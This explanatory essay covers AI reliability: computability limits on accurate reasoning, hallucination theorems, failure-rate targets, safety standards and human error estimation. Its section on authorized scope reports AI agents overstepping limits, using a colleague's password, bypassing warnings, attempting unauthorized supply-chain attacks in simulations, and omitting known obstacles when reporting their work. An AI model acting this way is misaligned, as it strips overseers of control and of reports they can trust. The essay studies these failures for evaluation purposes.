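The philosopher John Lucas in 1961 and the physicist Roger Penrose in 1989 argued that a limit on machines does not apply to people. They relied on a theorem of Kurt Gödel's. He showed how to take any consistent set of rules for proving statements of arithmetic and construct a true statement that the rules cannot prove, provided that a program could apply the rules and that they cover enough arithmetic. Lucas and Penrose argued that a person can still see that the statement is true. If people can do this for every set of rules that a machine might follow, then no such machine could do everything that human reasoning does.

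However, a person can prove only that the statement is true if the rules are consistent, and a machine following the rules can normally prove that too. To conclude that the statement is true, the person has to know that the rules are consistent. This may be reasonable for the rules of ordinary arithmetic, but Lucas and Penrose need it for whatever rules might describe a person's own reasoning. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, identify this as a core objection: people cannot be certain that their own reasoning is sound.

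Mathematicians sometimes publish false theorems, so the rules that describe what they actually assert may well be inconsistent. If a defender of Lucas dismissed these errors as slips that mathematicians withdraw once somebody points them out, the argument would apply only to an idealized mathematician who never slips, and would not show how reliable real ones are.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

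Panigrahy and Sharan do not try to show that people can do things no machine can. They prove a narrower result about AI systems that may abstain, which they published in 2026 at FORC, a computer science symposium. It concerns three properties:

- A system is *accurate* if it never makes a false claim. On every instance of a task it either answers correctly or abstains. If a randomized system gives an answer with any probability above zero, that answer must be correct.
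- A group of people *trusts* a system if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate. They may rely on a proof or on tests, and they may be mistaken.
- A system has *human-level reasoning* if it can solve, with some probability above zero, every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution. A single exception disqualifies it.

According to the main theorem, no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning all at once. "Accurate" here means infallible on the task, a far stricter standard than a high benchmark score.

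The proof resembles the one for the halting problem. Let A be an AI system that checks whether programs are "well-behaved", meaning that they halt on every input. In the simplest case, A always finishes and gives the same output for the same input. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program, Gödel_program, that calls A on Gödel_program's own text. The program loops forever if A outputs "well-behaved" and stops if A outputs anything else, including "don't know".

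An accurate A cannot output "well-behaved", because the program would then loop forever and the output would be false. So the program stops and is therefore well-behaved. Anyone who trusts that A is accurate can follow this proof and give the right answer, but A has to abstain.

The general proof also covers systems that behave randomly or might never finish. In this version, Gödel_program takes two inputs, a program P and a record T that is supposed to list the steps of a run of A on P. It first checks whether A could have taken every step in T. If T is valid and ends with the verdict that P is well-behaved, Gödel_program runs P on the pair (P, T) and adds "Not" to the front of the result. Otherwise it stops immediately.

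The first lemma is that if A is accurate, Gödel_program is well-behaved. Checking the record takes finite time, so only running P could go on forever. Gödel_program runs P only when A has judged P well-behaved. If A is accurate, P therefore halts, and so does Gödel_program.

The second lemma is that A can never output "well-behaved" for Gödel_program. Suppose it did, and let T be the record of that run. Given its own text and T as input, Gödel_program must output the word "Not" followed by its own output on that same input. This is a contradiction, because no finite output can equal itself with an extra word in front. Panigrahy and Sharan state the lemma without assuming that A is accurate, but the argument seems to need that assumption. If A is inaccurate, Gödel_program may keep calling itself and never output anything. A's verdict would then be wrong, but there would be no contradiction.

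The same method works for planning, where the task is to find a sequence of moves that reaches a goal or prove that none exists. With some conditions on A, it also works for every property that Rice's theorem covers, including whether a program ever enters a state defined as harmful.

### Versions with time limits and calibration

Whether a program halts within T steps is decidable, since anyone can run it for T steps and check. Panigrahy and Sharan still find a limit here by constructing a program that calls A to determine whether the program itself will halt within T steps. If A outputs "does not halt in given time limit", the program stops immediately. Otherwise, it loops forever.

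If A is accurate, the program cannot halt within T steps, because it halts only after A outputs the verdict that it won't. But if A outputs this verdict in at most T − c steps, where c is the small fixed number of steps the program takes outside A, the program halts within T steps and the verdict is false. An accurate A that runs for at most T − c steps therefore has to output "don't know". People who trust A to be accurate can prove in a few lines that the program won't halt within T steps, however large T is.

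This version limits A's speed rather than what it can eventually compute. If A takes more than T steps to answer, the time limit has already passed without the program halting, so A can correctly output "does not halt in given time limit".

Another version requires a form of calibration instead of accuracy. If a system outputs "halts" with nonzero probability, that probability must be within 0.25 of the program's actual probability of halting. The same rule applies to "does not halt". Unlike usual calibration, this doesn't require the system to state any confidence.

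The program for this version repeatedly runs A on the program's own text to estimate whether A outputs "halts" more than half the time. If it concludes that A does, it loops forever, and if it concludes that A doesn't, it stops. If A outputs "halts" 40 percent of the time, the program has at least a 99 percent chance of detecting that this is less than half and stopping. If A outputs "halts" 60 percent of the time, the program halts at most 1 percent of the time. At exactly 50 percent, the estimation will probably never finish, so the program halts at most 10 percent of the time. A can stay calibrated only if it never outputs "halts", in which case the program halts with a probability of at least 99 percent.

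The proof establishes that a calibrated A never gives the answer that is almost certainly right. It doesn't quite establish the theorem's claim that A must abstain every time, because with a tolerance of 0.25, A could output "does not halt" a tenth of the time and still satisfy the definition.

### Whether people come out ahead

Panigrahy and Sharan deny that these theorems show people will always reason better than machines, noting that human reasoning is limited and prone to error. The details of the proof also count against that conclusion.

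People solve Gödel_program only by assuming that A is accurate. A can also prove that *if* A is accurate, the program halts, but it cannot give "well-behaved" as its verdict. If developers gave a second AI system, B, the assumption that A is accurate, B would also get Gödel_program right, although somebody could construct another program to defeat B. The people's advantage over A comes from having a trustworthy premise about another reasoner, which an AI system can also have.

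The assumption can also be false. If A mistakenly outputs "well-behaved", the program loops forever, and everyone who trusted A and concluded that the program would halt is also wrong, so people who rely on the proof are only as reliable as A on this program.

An accurate A makes no mistake on the program either. It abstains, which slightly lowers its coverage and leaves its error rate at zero. Abstaining even once fails a test that requires a system to match people on every instance, but few buyers need that standard. Panigrahy and Sharan describe their results as worst-case and say that an accurate system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. They also suggest that self-referring cases may become less far-fetched as systems become more general. A company might, for example, use an AI system to review software that calls the same system. The problem would arise only if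 the software also did the opposite of whatever the system concluded about it.

A programmer could set a similar trap for a person. Suppose a program shows its own text to Anna, an experienced software engineer, and gives her an hour to type whether it will halt. If she types "halts", it loops forever. If she types anything else, or nothing, it halts when the hour is up. Anna can avoid a mistake only by not typing "halts", so a colleague who trusts her to be careful can predict that the program will halt. So can a computer given the assumption that Anna is never wrong. By a definition like Panigrahy and Sharan's, Anna would fall short of machine-level reasoning, because the computer can give a correct answer that she can't.

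Unlike A, Anna can correctly tell her colleague that the program will halt, because the program responds only to what she types. If A is deterministic, it always gives the same output for the same input, so it can't give an answer that is hidden from the program. To trap Anna fully, the program would have to include a simulation of her that always gave the same verdicts as she did.

If a computer could in principle simulate her that closely, the theorem would apply to the simulation just as it applies to A. Lucas and Penrose would deny that this is possible. The theorem cannot settle that dispute, because it covers only programs.

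### The claim that hallucination is inevitable

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they produce plausible but false statements. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) used an argument like the halting proof to claim that nobody can eliminate hallucination. They define a language model as a program that always finishes and gives one output for each input. A "ground truth" function assigns one correct output to every input. The model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output is wrong for at least one input.

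Their proof uses diagonalization, which a small invented example can illustrate. Three models answer three yes-or-no questions:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | no | **no** | yes |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | **yes** |
| "Correct" answer | no | yes | no |

The bottom row reverses the answers in bold, so Model 1 is wrong about question 1, Model 2 about question 2 and Model 3 about question 3. The first theorem extends this reversal to any endless list of models that a program can generate. In the second theorem, each correct output differs from the outputs of all the models up to that point in the list, so every model is wrong infinitely often. The third theorem is that for any computable language model, there is a ground truth on which it hallucinates. Xu and colleagues infer that no model can eliminate its hallucinations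 by checking its own work.

The theorems are valid, but their proofs define the correct answers as whatever the models do *not* output. Real facts, such as the capital of France, don't depend on what a model answers. The theorems show that every model would fail on some possible set of correct answers, but not that it would fail on the questions people actually ask. Xu and colleagues try to connect the two by arguing that their formal world is part of the real one. That supports the conclusion that no model can solve every possible problem, but it doesn't show that every model must make mistakes in a particular job, such as customer service.

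They also note that a model that never answers never hallucinates, and that their third theorem does not apply to a model that gets information from a database or another external tool. Some of their examples concern computing time rather than contrived truths, such as the task of listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet. At n = 30 there are more than a billion strings, and a model whose computing time grows too slowly with n must fail once n is large enough. A person would also fail, and either could decline the task.

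Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, replied by considering the probability of errors rather than their number. They accept the negative result and strengthen it, proving that there is a single ground truth for which every possible language model is wrong on infinitely many inputs. But an infinite set of inputs can be very unlikely to come up. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right about the first 20 questions and wrong about all the others makes infinitely many errors, but users encounter one about once in a million questions.

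Their positive theorem holds for any ground truth and any fixed probability distribution over inputs. With enough training data, a suitable training method can very probably bring the chance of hallucination below any chosen level above zero. The training answers must be correct, and the training questions must come from the same distribution as later questions.

The proof uses a program that memorizes short questions with their answers and returns a blank for everything else. Very long questions are rare enough to ignore, and a large enough dataset will include almost every short question the program is likely to get. However, an alphabet of 26 letters and a space allows about 4 × 10^28 strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues do not recommend memorization in practice, but they also prove that, without assumptions about how language works, any other method needs an enormous amount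 of data in the worst case.

Their theorem refutes the idea that diagonalization sets a minimum error rate, but it doesn't show that any real system can reach 99.9 percent reliability. They conclude that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause must be the data or the algorithm, including the computing time it needs.

The result also depends on the distribution of inputs staying the same. An error that ordinary users encounter once in a million questions could happen every day once an attacker finds a question that triggers it. A reliability claim that covers hostile users therefore needs evidence about the inputs they would choose.

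### Limits that depend on data and incentives

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, derive limits from statistics instead of computability. They reject the claim that all language models must hallucinate, and give a counterexample. A program would never hallucinate if it answered a fixed set of questions from a database, used a calculator for arithmetic, and responded "I don't know" to everything else.

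Their limits apply to base models, which are language models after the first stage of training, when they learn to imitate the distribution of a large body of text. Kalai and colleagues compare producing statements with recognizing valid ones. They imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid and half are random errors. A base model can take this test if it accepts every statement to which it assigns more than a certain probability. Its error rate when it produces text then satisfies

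error rate ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The ratio of valid statements to errors is small for a fact such as a birthday, because 364 dates are wrong. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts with their share of the training text. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual training objective keeps δ small. If the training text contains no clue to a person's birthday, the model can hardly do better than chance on the test, so a calibrated base model will usually produce wrong dates.

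"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses a method that goes back to Turing to estimate how often a model will face facts missing from its training data. The share of items that appear exactly once in a sample indicates how likely the next item is to be new. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should be wrong about at least 20 percent of birthdays.

Later training could teach the model to abstain when it doesn't know. According to Kalai and colleagues, this often fails because developers optimize models for benchmarks that reward guessing. A correct answer usually scores 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, so even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit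 for abstaining. Their explanation rests on this analysis of incentives, not on an experiment measuring how changes in scoring affect hallucinations.

Their proposed remedy is to include a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

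p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only when p is greater than t. The termination competition already works in a similar way. An error there costs 16 times as much as the corresponding correct answer earns, which amounts to a confidence target of about 94 percent.

The penalty rises from 9 points at a target of 90 percent to 999 points at 99.9 percent. Setting t at 99.9 percent therefore makes sense only if one wrong answer does about as much harm as 999 right answers do good.

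## Choosing how reliable a system has to be

Under a single confidence target of 99.9 percent, every wrong answer counts equally, but in most jobs some errors do much more harm than others. A misspelled street name on an invoice takes a few minutes to correct, while a misplaced decimal point in a prescription can kill a patient. Anyone who sets a reliability target therefore has to decide how many failures of each kind are tolerable.

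### From tolerable harm to a failure rate

One way to set the target is to start from the harm and work back to a failure rate:

1. List the ways the system can fail and group them by severity. Engineers call a systematic list of this kind a failure mode and effects analysis. It also records the likely causes of each failure and the signs that would reveal it.
2. Estimate how many demands the system will receive in a year.
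3. Multiply the number of demands by the rate of each kind of failure to get the expected number of failures.
4. Estimate what share of each kind somebody will catch before it does harm, or undo afterwards.
5. Decide how many of the remaining failures are tolerable in a year, and convert that number into a limit on the failure rate.

For one kind of failure, let N be the number of demands a year, q the failure rate per demand, and c the share of failures that somebody catches or undoes. The expected number of harmful failures a year is N × q × (1 − c). If at most L of them are tolerable, the limit is

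q ≤ L / (N × (1 − c))

The value of c is often the hardest to estimate. Pan and colleagues suggest measuring what fraction of violations the controls block before anything outside the system is affected, and how long people take to detect and repair the rest. A bank may be able to recall a payment on the same day but not a month later, so a failure counts as reversible only if somebody notices it in time.

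### Two systems with the same success rate

Suppose a company uses an AI system to draft invoices, which clerks check before sending, and a hospital group uses another to set drug doses, which nobody checks. Each system handles a million demands a year and succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, so it fails about 1,000 times. Assume that both have 900 minor failures, 95 serious ones and 5 of the worst kind, and that the clerks catch 90 percent of each kind in the invoices. The tolerable numbers of failures in the table are also invented. In practice, managers, doctors and regulators would have to choose them.

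| Kind of failure | Expected per year | Not caught | Tolerable per year | Limit per demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice: layout mistake | 900 | 90 | 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Invoice: wrong amount | 95 | 9.5 | 50 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Invoice: wrong bank account | 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Dose: slightly off, harmless | 900 | 900 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Dose: patient needs treatment | 95 | 95 | 1 | 1 in 1 million |
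| Dose: potentially fatal | 5 | 5 | 0.01 | 1 in 100 million |

The invoice system could fail twice as often and still meet all its limits. The dosing system meets its limit for harmless errors, but it makes 95 times as many serious errors and 500 times as many potentially fatal ones as its limits allow. If the developers eliminated all 100 dangerous errors, the dosing system's overall success rate would rise only from 99.90 to 99.91 percent.

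Adding a check would help the hospital group, but not enough. A pharmacist who caught 90 percent of the errors would reduce the potentially fatal ones from 5 a year to 0.5, which is still 50 times the limit. Checking also takes a lot of labor: a million invoices at 30 seconds each would take about 8,300 hours, or a year's work for roughly five full-time clerks. Since only one invoice in 1,000 contains an error, the clerks may stop looking closely and catch far fewer than 90 percent of the errors.

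Pan and colleagues combine all failures into one measure of risk by multiplying the probability of a violation by its average severity. Suppose a harmless dosing error counts as 1 point, a serious one as 100 and a potentially fatal one as 10,000. Over a year the dosing system would score 60,400 points, and the five potentially fatal errors would account for 83 percent of them. Preventing one of those five would lower the score about as much as preventing all the harmless and serious errors. The total therefore depends mostly on the rarest failures, whose rate is the hardest to estimate. Pan and colleagues note that this pattern is common for AI agents, whose failures are mostly benign but occasionally catastrophic. Separate limits for each level of severity also stop a developer from making up for a deadly error by fixing many trivial ones.

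A fixed limit on total errors per year requires a lower error rate per dose as the service grows. If the dosing system handled ten million doses a year, the limit for potentially fatal errors would be one in a billion doses, even though the risk to each patient had not changed. A regulator who cares mainly about the individual patient could set a fixed limit per dose instead. A regulator who cares about total deaths would need to know where the extra nine million doses come from. If doctors used to set them and made just as many errors, moving them to the system leaves the total unchanged.

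### Whether human level is enough

Many people would accept a system that is as reliable as the people who do the job now. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes roughly this approach by comparing automated vehicles with careful and competent human drivers.

A good argument for this position is that a stricter standard can do harm. Suppose the hospital group's doctors make 200 serious dosing errors per million doses, compared with the system's 95. If the group rejects the system for exceeding the limit of 1, about 105 more patients a year will need treatment. The group can still use the limit to guide later versions, but the system's failure to meet it is a poor reason to keep relying on doctors who make more errors.

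This argument works only if the system is at least as good as the doctors on the failures that matter most. A system that halves the serious errors but doubles the fatal ones may be worse overall. The hospital group may also have a better option than using either alone, such as having the system propose each dose and a doctor approve it.

### Whether AI has to be better than people

The online essay *AI demands unprecedented reliability* argues that AI needs to be more reliable than any earlier technology because people will depend on it more. Useful inventions are hard to give up, and they can fail after a society has come to rely on them, as the potato crop did in Ireland. AI systems also rely on one another, for example when one model summarizes a report that somebody wrote with the help of another. The essay rejects the reply that people are unreliable too, because humanity has so far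 survived while depending on people. It treats that survival as a kind of reliability that a new sort of agent has yet to demonstrate.

The essay is mainly about threats to human survival, and its author can only guess what level of reliability would be good enough. Its argument would not justify the same standard for every task. In a comment below the essay, a reader makes the more practical suggestion of asking which constraints need many nines of reliability.

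The argument for holding a single system such as the dose-setter to a stricter standard depends on errors that repeat. If 1,000 doctors each set 1,000 doses a year and independently get one dose in 1,000 wrong, they make about 1,000 errors a year in total, and almost always between 900 and 1,100. If one AI system sets all the doses, it could have the same long-run average by making no errors in 19 years out of 20 and 20,000 in the other year, because of a faulty update. But 20,000 errors in one year could fill the intensive care wards or use up the supply of an antidote, so they may do more than 20 times as much harm as 1,000.

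Repeated errors can also be easier to fix. If the hospital group discovers the faulty update after one day, only about 55 patients will have received a wrong dose, and a single correction protects everyone else, whereas retraining one careless doctor does not change how the other 999 work. The case for demanding more reliability from AI than from people is therefore strongest where a shared fault could go unnoticed for a long time, for example because the harm takes years to appear.

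### Where a lower standard will do

High reliability is unnecessary when errors do little harm and the user can spot them. A person who asks for ten possible names for a shop loses little if nine are bad. Search engines often return poor results but are still useful because people can ignore the bad links. Requiring 99.9% reliability for such tasks would delay a helpful product for little benefit.

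However, errors that look cheap can add up. Let h be the time a task takes by hand, k the time needed to check the tool's result, r the time needed to repair a failure, and p the tool's success rate. The tool saves time only if

k + (1 − p) × r < h

Suppose a task takes 5 minutes by hand, and a failure takes an hour to repair because somebody has to find the bad result and undo everything that later steps did with it. If an AI tool does the task with 90 percent reliability, repairs take an average of 6 minutes per task, so the tool wastes time even if checking its work takes no time. At 99 percent, the average falls to 0.6 minutes, and the tool saves time if checking takes less than 4.4 minutes per task.

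A short trial can easily hide how unreliable a tool is. Someone who tries a 90 percent reliable tool five times has a 59 percent chance of seeing no failures. A script that links several such tools will fail more often than a single tool, because every tool in it has to work.

The effort needed to repair failures matters as much as the success rate. Suppose a script collects prices from websites, fails on 10 percent of the pages and flags every page it could not read. A person can copy the prices from each flagged page by hand in 5 minutes, which adds only half a minute per page on average across all the pages. A 90 percent success rate is much more useful when, as here, the failures are easy to find and haven't affected anything else.

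An error also has to be visible to someone who will look for it. Pan and colleagues mention a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government that contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, apparently produced by AI. Anyone could have looked up the references before delivery. They also mention Air Canada's chatbot, which gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares. Customers who ask a chatbot about fares because they don't know the rules are unlikely to spot a wrong answer.

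### Numbers in safety standards

Aviation regulators set stricter limits for more severe failures. European and American guidance for large aircraft allows about one failure per 100,000 flight hours if the failure would significantly reduce safety margins. The limit is one per 10 million hours for a hazardous failure, which could kill a small number of people on board, and one per billion hours for a catastrophic failure, which would normally destroy the aircraft. No flight test could confirm the last figure directly, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years.

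The European guidance, AMC 25.1309, explains where the one-in-a-billion limit comes from. Historically, there was about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident per 10 million hours. They then assumed, by their own account arbitrarily, that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, and divided the allowance equally among them. One in a billion per flight hour is therefore the limit for each possible failure, and the limit for all of an aircraft's systems together is 100 times higher.

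IEC 61508, a general standard for safety systems that use electronics or software, defines four safety integrity levels, or SILs. An engineer works out how much a safety function has to reduce a risk, then chooses the level that provides that reduction. The standard defines each level by a probability of failure per demand for functions that act no more than once a year, and by a failure rate per hour for those that act more often.

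| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

For example, suppose the pressure in a tank rises dangerously once every ten years and a valve has to release it. If the owner can tolerate a rupture once in 50,000 years, the valve system may fail on at most one demand in 5,000, which corresponds to SIL 3.

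The dosing system's limit looks much stricter per dose than per hour. It allows 0.01 potentially fatal errors a year, or one in 100 million doses. Because the system sets more than 100 doses an hour, this is about one error per 900,000 hours, which corresponds only to SIL 1. This compares only the rates, since IEC 61508 assigns levels to safety functions and not to whole medical services.

Both sets of rules require more than these numbers for software. Hardware wears out at rates that engineers can estimate, but a mistake in a program causes a failure every time the same conditions arise. Aviation regulators and IEC 61508 therefore require more rigorous software development and testing as the consequences of failure become more severe. A developer cannot show that an AI system meets SIL 3 with a 99.9 percent success rate alone.

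Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their life, but the Act does not set a numerical standard. In the instructions for use, providers have to declare the accuracy level and the metrics they used. Other articles make "appropriate" somewhat more specific. Article 8 refers to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, and Article 9 requires the provider to judge whether the remaining risk, from each hazard and overall, is acceptable. Article 15 would probably apply to the dosing system but not to the invoice system, which probably would not count as high-risk.

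Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), they now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

### Staying within authorized scope

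Staying within authorized scope is a separate requirement from doing the task correctly, as the agent that renamed its chat account showed. If the invoice agent uses a colleague's password to look up a customer's missing address in another department's database, the clerk sees a correct invoice and approves it. A check that catches 90 percent of wrong amounts may catch none of these violations. They need a separate limit, and somebody has to monitor the agent's actions as well as its output.

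Pan and colleagues treat conduct as a separate level of failure with its own controls. They recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its permissions as if it were untrusted software. They also cite experiments with groups of agents that delegate work to one another. In some groups, longer chains of delegation led to more authorization violations even when the agents completed more of their tasks.

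OpenAI faced this problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, a model meant to do complex tasks with little human help. The company had planned to release it in October 2026 but confirmed on 28 September that it had abandoned the release. The Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model had improved on "model laziness", or stopping before a task is finished, but had fallen short on staying within its authorized scope and on telling users what work it had done. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, citing the Wall Street Journal, adds that the model sometimes went ahead without asking permission or tried to use outside tools when this could be unsafe.

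Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports Jain as saying that it is hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles. A likely reason is that obstacles and limits can look alike. When a tool rejects a request, the agent may have made a typing error, or it may lack permission. An agent that has learned to keep trying will do better after a typing error but worse when it lacks permission, unless it can tell the two apart.

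Persistence and obedience don't always conflict, though. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports on GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released shortly after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. It beat its predecessor, GPT-6 Sol, by 6.4 percentage points on the DeepSWE coding test and tried to get around warnings less often, in 23.5 percent of cases compared with 64.4 percent. The older and more expensive GPT-6 Astra had the same coding score as GPT-6.1 Sol but a lower circumvention rate, 17.4 percent, which a buyer who looked only at coding scores would have missed.

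A model that stays within scope on one test may not do so on another. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test in which models face difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorized target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations. These attacks reach a target through software it relies on. The requirement to stay within scope therefore has to list specific forbidden actions, just as the table of dosing errors lists specific kinds of harm.

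OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes separate tests for bypassing restrictions, exceeding permissions and misleading users about obstacles. The company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI is investigating the cause, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Jain's statement about GPT-6.1 Astra gave no numerical limit for either fault, so outsiders cannot tell how far that model fell short or whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the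 same standard.

A company that sets its own limit also needs to know how often its work would put an agent in a situation where it might break a rule. Tests that deliberately provoke violations don't measure this. If one invoice in 10,000 triggers a warning that the agent could bypass, and the agent bypasses 17.4 percent of these warnings, a company that processes a million invoices a year would have about 17 violations.

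## Measuring how reliable people are

A regulator who requires an AI system to be as reliable as a person has to specify which person. Britain's "careful and competent" driver is sober, awake and watching the road, unlike some real drivers. In other jobs, the person might be a beginner or an expert, work alone or in a team, and have good or bad equipment. These choices can change the human error rate more than tenfold, so they can affect whether an AI system passes.

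### Choosing the person

The effect of expertise depends on the task. *Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) reports an experiment with 36 licensed operators from Korean nuclear plants and 36 nuclear engineering students. Each person worked alone on a simplified control-room simulator. On the simpler of two simulators, students made errors on 0.94 percent of tasks and operators on 0.65 percent. On the more complicated one, students made errors on 0.95 percent and operators on 0.30 percent. An AI system that made errors on 0.5 percent of the tasks on the complicated simulator would be more reliable than the students but less reliable than the operators.

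Error rates also depend on a person's condition and surroundings. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) estimates that people make about 2.4 times as many errors at their worst hour, around 3 a.m., as at their best, around 4 p.m. Every 24 hours without sleep raises the error rate by about 20 percent. Distraction can raise it up to fourfold, time pressure about elevenfold, and unfamiliarity with the task about seventeenfold. These are mostly worst-case estimates, so slight time pressure would raise the error rate less than elevenfold.

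Even "the average driver" is ambiguous. Alyssa Vance's essay *Humans are very reliable agents* (2022), about how rarely people make fatal mistakes, led its readers to argue over which driver self-driving cars should be compared with. One wanted to use a rested, attentive driver, because the accident statistics include people who are drunk, tired or texting. Another replied that the mean is the right comparison if machines replace everybody, and that the median driver is much better than the mean.

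Suppose nine drivers each crash once per million miles and a tenth crashes 11 times, and all ten drive equally far. The median is 1 and the mean is 2. A machine that crashes 1.5 times per million miles would prevent a quarter of the crashes if it replaced all ten drivers. If it replaced only the nine good ones, crashes on their trips would increase by half. The right comparison depends on who stops driving. Robot taxis would at first replace taxi drivers, who are probably sober, but the same reader pointed out that cheap rides might later replace some drunk or tired drivers.

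Better tools don't always make people more reliable. In Park and colleagues' data, participants started up a simulated reactor with either automatic or manual controls. The students' error probability was about four times as high on the automated tasks, apparently because many of them stopped watching the core temperature while the automatic control raised the reactor's power. The licensed operators showed no significant difference. The students' result is significant only at the 90 percent level, but it is a reason to measure people with the equipment they would use.

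When the decision is whether to replace people with an AI system, the natural comparison is with whoever would otherwise do the work, in their usual condition and with their usual tools and colleagues. If a hospital wants an AI system to take over from a tired night team, the right baseline is that team's error rate, not a rested specialist's. A lawmaker setting a minimum standard may reasonably use a competent person as the baseline instead, since few people want to license a machine that drives as badly as a drunk driver.

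### Building an estimate from parts

Trained people fail so rarely at many important tasks that nobody has enough failures to count. Human reliability analysts therefore often build an estimate from the parts of a task. The best-known way of doing this is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, wrote up for the NRC, the American nuclear regulator. The analyst works through six steps:

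1. Break the task into small elements, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch.
2. Look up a nominal error probability for each element in the handbook's tables.
3. Adjust it for conditions such as stress, skill and the quality of the displays.
4. Adjust it again for dependence, since somebody who has just made one mistake may be more likely to make the next.
5. Draw a tree in which every element branches into success and failure.
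6. Add up the probabilities of all the paths that end in failure of the task.

If an operator has to open two valves and has a 0.003 probability of forgetting each, independently, the task fails with probability 1 − 0.997², or 0.00599. Adding the two probabilities gives 0.006. According to *Review of human reliability assessment methods* (Bell and Holroyd, 2009), analysts can use this kind of approximation when all the error probabilities are 0.01 or smaller.

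Dependence makes a much bigger difference. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with a formula for the probability of failing a second task after failing the first. In the table, N is the probability of failing the second task if the first has no influence on it. The last two columns assume that each task has a failure probability of 1 in 100 on its own.

| Dependence | Formula | Second failure after the first | Both fail |
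|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 6% | 1 in 1,700 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 15% | 1 in 660 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 50.5% | 1 in 200 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1 in 100 |

If the second task is a colleague's check of the first person's work, an analyst who treats the two people as independent expects an error to get past both once in 10,000 times. With high dependence, perhaps because the colleague trusts the first person and barely looks, the figure is 1 in 200, so the check only halves the number of errors.

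The formulas are exact, but the analyst must judge which level of dependence applies. In SPAR-H, a later and quicker NRC method that uses THERP's dependence model, the analyst considers the crew, the time between the actions, their location and the cues available. Two careful analysts could still disagree about whether a case is moderate or high, and in this example their answers would differ by a factor of more than three.

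### HEART's formula, with an example

The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, or HEART, takes less work. Jerry Williams proposed it in 1985, and analysts have since used it in the rail, aviation, medical and chemical industries as well as nuclear power. Instead of breaking a task into small elements, the analyst assigns it to one of nine generic types, each with a nominal error probability. The analyst then picks the relevant items from a list of 38 error-producing conditions. Each condition has a maximum multiplier, E, and the analyst judges what proportion of its full effect, p, applies in the case at hand. The formula is

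HEP = nominal probability × [(E₁ − 1) × p₁ + 1] × [(E₂ − 1) × p₂ + 1] × …

where HEP stands for human error probability. If a condition is absent, p is 0 and its bracket equals 1, so it changes nothing. If the condition applies in full, p is 1 and the bracket equals E.

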